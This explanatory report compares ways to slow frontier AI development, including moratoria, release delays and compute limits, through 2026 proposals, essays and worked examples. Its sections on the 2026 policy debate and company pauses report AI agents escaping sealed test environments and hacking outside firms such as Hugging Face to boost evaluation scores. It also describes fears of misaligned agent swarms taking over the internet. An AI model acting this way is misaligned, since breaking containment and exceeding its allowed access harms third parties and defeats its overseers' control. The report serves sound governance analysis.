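# Defining an AI development slowdown: moratoria, release delays and capability limits compared

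## What a rule to slow AI development has to specify

An AI development slowdown is any law, agreement or voluntary practice that makes more capable AI models arrive later than they otherwise would. People have proposed one since at least 2023. In the summer and autumn of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, some of those companies' chief executives and a few American lawmakers backed the idea. They did not all have the same rule in mind. A government could forbid large training runs for a time, or make companies withhold finished models from the public. It could also keep a new model away from the engineers building the next one, bar models above some level of ability, or ration computing power. Two such rules can specify the same number of days and still slow the technology by very different amounts.

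### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Work on one begins with research, in which staff and, increasingly, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code) try changes to the training method and data, usually at small scale, and keep what works. Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and finish tasks, largely by setting it problems and rewarding success. The developer can then begin internal deployment, which means using the model inside the company. Public release, through a chat product or a connection that other companies' software can call, comes last, if it happens at all.

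These stages overlap. While one model serves customers, its successor may be in training, and the ideas for the model after that may exist only as experiments. All three stages use the same stock of specialised chips, whose output people in the field call compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) divides a company's compute into five categories: serving customers, running classifiers that watch for misuse, capabilities research, other research, and idle time. Capabilities research is work that makes future models more capable. Larsen and Dean include experiments on algorithms and data, making and filtering training data, training runs, and any internal use of finished models to support these activities. They also include work that improves both safety and capability, and they concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

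A rule can act on any stage of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes AI forecasts and policy proposals, sets out four options for the US government. The first is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers. The second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety work that the company must publish, which leaves less for other research and training without forbidding either. The third delays internal deployment, so that companies could use a model for AI research only some months after its training ended, perhaps nine. The fourth is a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside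 assessors would estimate. None of the four restricts public release, and a model can speed up its developer's research whether or not the public has it.

The choice of stage matters because work that the rule doesn't cover will continue. If a government delays only training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, and the first run after the delay can use all of them at once. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up a "software overhang" and warns that it could produce a sudden burst of progress when the runs resume.

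### Why speed became a policy question in 2026

The speed of AI development is attracting new interest because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help build the next. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

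People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean two different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not built such a system and that this outcome was not inevitable. Others use the term for what already happens, where people direct the research and models do more and more of it. A ban based on the first definition would forbid nothing that companies were known to be doing in 2026, while one based on the second would forbid much of their ordinary engineering.

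Outsiders cannot easily tell how fast partly automated AI research is advancing. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average in 2021–2025, but code volume is a poor measure of research progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

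The closest outside look came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers. Its team spent 11 weeks between August and October reviewing internal performance data, compute and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The opening notice of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot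 retrace the reasoning. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the company was days away from selling shares to the public. These are reasons to distrust the size of the estimate more than its direction, since even the low end of the range is an acceleration.

Two texts brought the matter into policy. The first was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement from July 2026 that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that society might need more time, but that every company and country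 is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

The statement's signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought this distinction made such a broad coalition possible. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he believed companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that a phrase like "address emerging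 risks" could refer to AI agents that break into companies today or to machines that one day replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, and approved of it.

The statement's timing helped, because on July 21, a week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

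The second text, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is a September essay that gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building AI. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents will do. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes a plan with three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators standing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third step is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

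Amodei also answered the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks it was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little by studying them for such behavior. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on the safety work that people do during it. A rule that stops safety researchers from working with the newest models is then worse than one that creates the same delay but lets them continue.

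### What people mean by pacing

"Pacing" became the usual word for slowing AI development, but people use it to mean different things. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, he followed up with five principles for legislation and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, which also uses the word, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists OpenAI among those who want to pace, and OpenAI has proposed limits of its own.

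Lifland gives the most exact definition, in which to pace is to intervene so as to "delay the time at which AIs at a given capability level are developed". This defines pacing by its outcome, so a rule that stops some activity without delaying the next level of capability does not count. A delay is also relative to what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe and people disagree about. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the July statement say they want AI to go fast but mean a speed well short of an intelligence explosion. Most signatories want AI to go at least that fast, and are trying to prevent something much faster. Part of the disagreement over slowing down is therefore about how fast AI would develop without a rule.

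Lifland asks four questions about any pacing proposal. The first is whether it is conditional. A 10% cap on the share of compute used for AI research is unconditional if it applies throughout the period of rapid progress. A conditional rule applies only when a risk assessment or capability test triggers it, so it may bind some companies and not others, or bind the same company one week and not the next. Some proposals fall between the two, and officials adjust the strictness over time without criteria fixed in advance.

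Lifland then asks which safeguards the proposal requires, such as a ban on "neuralese", which is reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of words people can read. The third question is which inputs to AI research the proposal restricts, the most obvious being compute. Lifland thinks every serious proposal has to answer this question, because a rule requiring safeguards needs a fallback restriction for when a company lacks them, such as a stop to all training runs above a certain size.

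Finally, a rule has to specify what must be verified. Lifland says nearly every scheme requires an account of how much compute a company has and how the company uses it, since the simplest way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This holds even for a rule that does not mention compute. For example, to confirm that a company is keeping a new model out of its own research, an inspector has to know that no internal workloads run that model and that staff are not getting the same help from the public version or a competitor's product.

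AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "the problem with getting pacing done is that no one knows what that means". Until its meaning is settled, opponents attack plans that nobody holds and supporters promise benefits that would not come. Leicht also expects the speed of AI to frighten politicians into acting one day. If no worked-out mechanism is ready by then, they will resort to a blunt measure, such as shutting a laboratory or two, banning new models, or calling in the chief executives and telling them that recursive self-improvement is now illegal.

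The complaint is a little unfair to Lifland, whose definition had appeared eight days earlier, but defining the goal still falls well short of writing a rule that a company could obey or break. Leicht sorts the candidate rules into limits on inputs, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and speed limits that allow only so much progress at a time. He would combine all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone can want every model to pass strict tests without caring how quickly models improve, or oppose such tests but still want slower progress so that defenders and institutions have time to react. Amodei ties the two together, since he wants pacing to ensure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

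### Date, rate and level

A rule to slow AI development can limit how early AI reaches a given level of capability, how fast capability rises, or how high it goes.

A date limit forbids a company from taking a step before a given day, such as starting a training run before January. It delays all later progress by at most the length of the wait. The delay can shrink afterwards if research continues during the wait and the company catches up.

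If a rule limits the rise in capability to *r* points a year on some agreed scale, a developer at level *A* needs at least (*B* − *A*)/*r* years to reach level *B*. Suppose the rule allows 10 points a year and the developer would otherwise gain 20. Gaining 20 points then takes two years instead of one, and gaining 40 takes four years instead of two, so the delay grows with the size of the gain.

A limit on a level sets a maximum. It does not slow progress until that maximum is reached. Progress then stops until the condition for going higher is met, which may take a week or never happen.

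A limit set by date needs only a calendar to enforce, but the other two kinds require a measure of capability that all parties accept. Caps on compute avoid this requirement by restricting an input, but their effect on the rate of progress can only be estimated, and better algorithms can gradually reduce that effect.

### The blanks in every rule

Whichever kind of limit its authors choose, a rule is incomplete until it settles the following.

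- Who is covered: a single company, all developers above some size, or everyone within a country's reach.
- Which activity the rule restricts. "Deploying" a model can mean selling access to it or letting one's own engineers use it, and "training" may or may not include small experiments.
- What triggers the restriction, which could be a date, a test score, an incident or the completion of a model.
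- How long it lasts, and from what moment the time runs. A developer that may decide for itself when a model counts as finished can start the clock early.
- The exit condition, meaning the event or finding that ends the restriction. Without one, a stop either lapses on a fixed day whatever the danger, or has no end.
- Who checks compliance, and what they are allowed to see.
- What the penalty is. A fine that is small beside the profit from being first works as a price.

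The texts of 2026 leave most of this list unspecified. The signatories of the July statement deliberately specified none of it. Amodei's September essay names the people who would check and the companies that would have to coordinate, but gives only "adequate time" in place of a length or an exit condition. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), also in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework and to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" their race for capability. That is an exit condition, but the letter gives no measure of either safety progress or the race for capability. The nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues is more definite, since it specifies an activity, a length and a starting point.

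### An invented developer

Real companies disclose so little that the effect of specifying a rule's missing details is easiest to show with an invented company. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, starting on day 0. Its engineers start using each model internally at once, and the public gets it 60 days later. Each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. The company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, an illustrative figure from an example disclosure by Larsen and Dean.

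Call the speed of research with the day-0 model 1.

| Period | Newest model in internal use | Speed of research | Work done, in days at the day-0 speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days 0–120 | First | 1 | 120 |
| Days 120–240 | Second | 1.5 | 180 |
| Days 240–360 | Third | 2.25 | 270 |

In 360 days the developer completes 570 days' worth of research. In the next 360, if nothing intervenes, it completes about 1,924. The example assumes that the interval between models stays at 120 days, so the extra research makes the step from each model to the next larger. Real research may run into limits left out of this arithmetic, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, and the acceleration here is steeper than METR's figure for Anthropic, a rough doubling.

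If a government imposes "a 60-day delay" on this developer, the effect depends on which step is delayed. If it is public release, customers receive each model on the day its successor is finished, but the speeds in the table do not change, because the engineers already have the model. If it is internal use, the engineers spend the first half of every 120-day cycle working with the older, slower model. If it is the start of pretraining, the next model comes up to 60 days late, while the researchers keep working with the model they already have.

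## Moratoria: stopping training for a set time or until a condition is met

A moratorium is a rule that stops a named activity for a set time or until a condition is met. AI moratoria nearly always apply to training, and usually only to the training of frontier models, so companies can keep selling their existing models, which people often overlook. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the character who supports a pause explains that the United States and China would slow the training of new AIs while still running the kinds people use now.

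A calendar moratorium ends on a fixed day, even if the developer wasted the time. A conditional moratorium can last as long as the danger does, because it ends when someone finds that a stated condition holds, such as that a new safeguard works. This requires whoever judges the condition to be honest and competent.

A moratorium's start can also depend on a condition. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work while the model's capabilities are analysed. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which may forbid competitors from agreeing to pause together.

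Many moratoria combine a date with a condition by using the words "at least". The date then sets a minimum, and somebody still has to decide when the moratorium ends.

### Six months in 2023

The best-known proposal came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories of its open letter asked every AI lab to stop at once, for six months or longer, any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model (Fortune, 2023). They wanted the moratorium to be "verifiable" but did not say how to verify it. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose it.

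The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to at least three things: a model's performance, its size, or the compute used to train it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed the letter within days, described a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". But a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developer trains it for longer or on better data. Other people in the debate took the limit to be training compute. The FAQs also said that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

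If "powerful" refers to size or training compute, a rival could not have known whether its next model would exceed GPT-4, because OpenAI had published neither figure. If it refers to ability, a developer would find out that it had breached the moratorium only after doing so, because a model's abilities can't be measured until it has been at least partly trained.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a training pause of at least six months and set no maximum. It said that powerful AI systems should be developed only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive", but did not specify whose confidence would count.

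No developer stopped, although the letter had attracted more than 30,000 signatories six months later (The Guardian, 2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, said that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. The episode suggests that a public appeal, however many people sign it, does not relieve a company of the fear that its rivals will continue. It is poor evidence about how a moratorium works, because none took effect.

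### A ban with two exit conditions

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed with a shorter statement that sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do this "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The institute now counts 71,390 signatories.

The statement would ban developing superintelligence, rather than a kind of training run. Its preamble, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Ordinary AI tools fall outside the ban, and the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, promises a renaissance built on them. A company that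 trains a somewhat better general-purpose model every few months could therefore deny at each step that it was developing superintelligence. To enforce the ban, a government would have to set the limit well below superintelligence.

Nobody has the job of certifying either exit condition. For the scientific one, a government could ask a national academy, set up an international panel like the one on climate change, or survey researchers. These methods could give different answers, and the result would depend heavily on which experts were chosen, because many of those who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next one. "Broad" could mean two-thirds of the experts or nearly all of them. They would also have to agree on how developers will behave, because the condition is that superintelligence *will be* built safely, and a hurried developer could ignore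 a safe method even if one existed.

Public buy-in looks easier to measure, because pollsters can ask people about it. Mowshowitz reports that the campaign's own polling on the ban found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. A poll on lifting the ban would need a different question, a required level of support and a decision about which countries' publics count, since people in every country would bear the risk. A vote in a legislature would be more stable than a poll but less direct. Until somebody settles these points, the prohibition would continue by default, even if the scientific questions were resolved.

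### Stops that companies imposed on themselves

Two companies stopped some training in 2026. OpenAI was the first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again on September 25. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected it would have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

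The newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), gives the fullest account of what the September stop covered. Five days earlier, an agent being trained in a sealed environment had exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its newest models, as well as any internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued. The company decided to begin a new training run, with more measures to align the model's aims with what its developers intend, rather than restart the interrupted one.

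An incident triggered OpenAI's pause, which would end when the company itself was confident enough to resume. The pause was broader than a ban on large training runs because it also covered testing. Abandoning a run sets a developer back further than pausing it, because the developer loses the training already done as well as the days of the stop.

Anthropic made a narrower stop. Amodei announced in November that the company would require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It had therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for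 AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as did all other work that the ban on one pretraining run did not cover, such as further training of already pretrained models. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

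Commenters on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) debated whether Anthropic had really paused. One asked whether it had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would bring out a whistleblower. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to sacrifices that a gap between runs would not explain, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment.

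The doubt is reasonable because the length of a delay depends on a start date only the company knows. If Anthropic's engineers would not have been ready until four weeks after the original date, a six-week delay set them back two weeks. An outside evaluator with access to the company's plans could check this, but the public cannot.

### Whether one company should stop alone

Neither company made its stop depend on what competitors did. In autumn 2026, a separate dispute began over whether a company should stop in the hope that others would follow.

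In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among AI safety researchers, argues against the view that leading companies that take alignment seriously must stop now, and their employees quit, whatever anyone else does. Alexander calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and sets out two other plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Plan C applies if nobody achieves one. Under Plan C, these companies would keep ahead of those that don't take alignment seriously, agree on a pause among themselves when superintelligence is close, and use their whole lead for alignment research. They would release the result at the last moment before a less careful rival caught up.

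The argument assumes that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, that without one somebody will build superintelligence, and that it matters who does. It also assumes that a month of lead is worth more at the end of the race than at the beginning, because researchers could then use nearly superintelligent AIs for alignment work. A company that stops today uses up its lead while its models are still too weak to help much with that work.

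In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that SURA is not the kind of unilateral pause worth arguing about. He describes a better one, in which a company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capabilities research too. The company defines the pause itself, based on its existing teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offers to tighten the definition with them over time. Staff move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

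Irving's case holds only if a visible stop has a fair chance of influencing rivals or governments, the company can tell whether it has done so, and the company has not fallen too far behind when it resumes. Irving also denies that it is easier to get a company to promise "we will stop if you stop" than to get it to simply stop. The promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies tend not to do. Irving's own rule for resuming also depends on such evidence. If one rival halts its large runs but keeps its researchers at work, and another promises to halt next quarter, the company that stopped first has to decide whether the others have followed.

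The case for one company stopping alone can depend heavily on whether it can resume later. Dearnaley supposes that things go well with a probability of 80% if a careful company builds the technology quickly, and 60% if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone lowers the chance of success unless it changes what others do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a general pause would raise the chance to 95%, and let *q* be the chance that one company's stop brings about such a pause. If the company stops for good, the overall chance of success is 0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.80 only when *q* is above 57%. If it instead resumes after a failed attempt, with part of its lead gone and its chance of success down to 75%, the overall chance is 0.95*q* + 0.75(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.80 when *q* is above 25%.

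Irving's version therefore requires much less optimism than the one Alexander attacks. Twenty-five per cent is still a high threshold for a single announcement, and it rises if a failed attempt does more harm. If the figure for a failed attempt is 70% instead of 75%, *q* has to be above 40%.

Other critics disputed Alexander's premises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that a global pause may well fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, but expects that reasonable calls to stop will, on balance, help even the companies' fallback plan. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects the reasoning behind that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, because any group convinced of its own goodness can use the same reasoning to justify going faster. He wants people to act in ways that would still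 be good if everyone acted that way.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of a reply in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Everyone in the exchange would thus welcome a coordinated moratorium, but they disagree about what a company should do before one exists.

A government could structure a pause like Irving's, in the hope of reaching a treaty. Lifland wants an American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations on an international slowdown to follow. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

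### Four hard cases

A moratorium on training has to settle what counts as training, and the proposals differ most over activities near the edge.

A rule that bars companies from starting large training runs does not affect a run that began the day before it took effect, so it gives every company a reason to start early. Anthropic's delay was of this kind, since it moved a starting date. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted labs to stop training, which would also have halted runs in progress. This stricter approach leaves open whether a developer may keep a half-trained model and resume training later or must discard it, as OpenAI chose to do in September.

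Further training of an existing model is harder to classify. A developer can make a model much more capable after pretraining without making it larger, so the institute's "larger than GPT-4" reading would allow this. Anthropic's delay did not cover further training either. Yet a ban on all further training would also stop a company from teaching a model to resist a newly discovered attack. If safety training were exempt, somebody would have to judge each case, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

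Many small runs can undermine a limit on large ones. If the rule caps each run separately, a developer can run hundreds of experiments under the cap to learn which methods to use in its first large run after the limit ends. Irving's narrower option permits this. The broader option forbids "capability-focused" small-scale work, but lets the company decide which experiments qualify.

Finally, research can continue without large training runs. Engineers can use existing models to help them rewrite training software, prepare data and test ideas. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, therefore concludes that a robust pause must also prohibit research into more efficient algorithms. It rejects the usual ways of setting the limit, such as freezing every company at its current level, letting laggards catch up with the leader, and capping the chips one company may own or the compute in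 one run. Instead, it favours a measure from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

The measure in *AI breakout time* is how long a well-equipped team that broke the rules would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. Each improvement in the permitted models shortens that time, because better models speed up research. The essay sets a target of two to three years, so that governments would probably still have one year to notice and react even if the estimate is badly wrong. It estimates that full recursive self-improvement was only one to two years away at the existing rate of progress, so a freeze would not be enough, and the proposal includes destroying the weights of the strongest existing models. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level again. Few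 other proposals would reduce existing capabilities, but the reasoning applies to any moratorium that leaves capable models in researchers' hands, because the capability level at which a stop begins affects how easily someone can evade it.

### The fear that a pause would never end

Some opponents of a moratorium worry that it would be permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria on technologies into those that were short and those that became lasting law. The short ones include the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Biologists ended the 1974 halt within about a year, after agreeing on safety guidelines. The moratorium on commercial whaling that governments adopted in 1982 is still in force. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that an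 indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one, and warns that campaigning for a pause without stating its length makes an indefinite one more likely.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that money would bring about the same result without any law. On this account two things drive AI forward: the steady improvement of chips, and the rapid growth of investment. Investors depend on momentum. Once a pause broke it, restarting would be hard, and the field would enter an "AI winter", a long slump with only better chips to move it along. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence a worse fate than a moderate risk of extinction, so even a small chance of a permanent stop weighs heavily in the argument.

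Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the worry that a pause would last forever close to incomprehensible. Grace argues that if AI is as valuable as its builders believe, people will not forget about it, and a later generation can decide to start again. Grace compares the objection to a burning man refusing water in case he can never get warm again. Investors also have less reason to pull out over a moratorium on training than wolajacy supposes, because companies could still earn money from their existing models. Grace's reply works better against the fear of a permanent pause than against the concern that better medicine would have saved people who die during a twenty-year delay.

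This objection applies more strongly to the 2025 statement than to the 2023 letter or either company's pause, because the statement requires two separate findings before anyone may proceed. Having a rule expire unless a legislature renewed it could prevent an accidental permanent ban, but the rule might then end too soon each time it came up for renewal.

### The fear that progress would jump afterwards

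The opposite worry is that AI progress would rebound too quickly after a pause, because new chips would pile up during the stop along with a "software overhang" of unused ideas. Safeguards designed for the old models would then have to work on a much stronger one with little warning. According to a comment in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire*, progress may partly catch up with its earlier trend after a temporary slowdown, so that powerful AI arrives later but the critical period just before it is shorter. That would be the worst period to shorten if Alexander is right about when alignment research is most productive.

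The fear that a pause would cause a slump in investment is hard to fully reconcile with the fear that chips and ideas would pile up during it. A slump would leave few new chips to pile up, while a large stock of chips and ideas would make it easy to start again. Which fear is more realistic probably depends on the length of the pause. Teams would stay together and chip orders would stand over six months, but not over ten years.

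Supporters of a pause can argue that it still causes some delay if developers only partly catch up afterwards. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) discusses "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, counts progress that builds up during a pause among the real costs, and warns that such costs can sometimes outweigh the benefits of a given form of restraint. Carlsmith still concludes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant positive difference.

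A rule can also reduce the jump in capabilities after a pause, either by covering research, as *AI breakout time* proposes, or by letting development resume only slowly, as Lifland wants if talks with China fail. Both are harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because ideas are harder to detect than data centres. A government can also use the pause to build institutions that outlast it. Another participant in the 2023 debate thought a pause would be useful only if this happened.

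### A 180-day stop

The hypothetical developer from the previous section finishes a model every 120 days, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Suppose a government bans all large training runs for 180 days from day 120, just after the developer finishes its second model. Suppose too that half of each gain in capability comes from large runs and half from research the ban allows.

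With the second model, the company would normally do 1.5 days' worth of work per day, measured at the day-0 speed. During the ban only half of that counts, so in 180 days it makes 135 days' worth of progress, which would have taken 90 days without the ban. When the ban ends on day 300, the company is where it would otherwise have been on day 210, and it stays 90 days behind from then on.

| Capability equal to | No stop | All large runs stop | Runs already under way may finish |
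| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The third model | Day 240 | Day 330 | Day 240 |
| The fourth model | Day 360 | Day 450 | Day 390 |

If a share *f* of progress continues during a stop of *T* days, a given capability arrives about (1 − *f*) × *T* days late. A ban that also covered research would reduce *f* to zero, making the delay the full 180 days. If new chips let the developer make its first run after the ban larger, and so recover a third of what it missed, the delay falls to 60 days.

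The formula understates the delay because it treats ideas and large training runs as interchangeable. If no amount of research could replace the missing runs, the developer would reach the third model's level close to 180 days late. The formula also slightly understates the delay from longer stops, because the developer misses the faster research that its next model would have made possible. A 360-day stop delays progress by about 200 days instead of 180.

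The last column of the table gives the result when the developer begins its third run the day before the ban and the rule lets that run finish. The third model arrives on time, on day 240. The ban then blocks the next run for only 60 days. Half of the developer's progress continues during that time, so the 180-day moratorium delays the fourth model by 30 days.

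## Delaying the public release of a finished model

Under a release delay, a developer temporarily withholds a finished model from the public or offers it only to selected users, whereas a moratorium on training prevents a new model from being built. Outsiders can easily check compliance with a release delay, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. The US government used this kind of rule twice in June 2026.

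Many release delays are staged, meaning that access widens step by step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a staged release as one spread over a predetermined period, with the gaps between stages meant for work that reduces risk, such as monitoring for malicious use and studying possible harms. A developer can publish a weak version first and stronger ones later, give the full model to a few users and then to more, or sell everybody a version with some abilities blocked.

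### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's account, explains that OpenAI withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

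Some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model was a smart precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported that August. According to the magazine, OpenAI began to describe a "staged release" only in May, when it revised that decision. OpenAI later described the stages as its plan from the beginning. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because outsiders can hold a developer to a schedule only if it announces one in advance.

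For the last stage, OpenAI planned in August to publish the largest version in a few months, unless a partner's research or malicious use of the 774-million version changed its mind. It found minimal evidence of misuse and went ahead. That finding is hard to interpret, because the model may have been harmless all along, or the warning may have given people time to prepare. Other developers had released larger language models in the meantime, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The delay probably offered much less protection by then, because a developer acting alone can withhold an ability from the public only until somebody else releases it.

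In a staged release, whoever chooses the early users has considerable influence over what everyone else learns about the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, partly because testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

### One model, two levels of access

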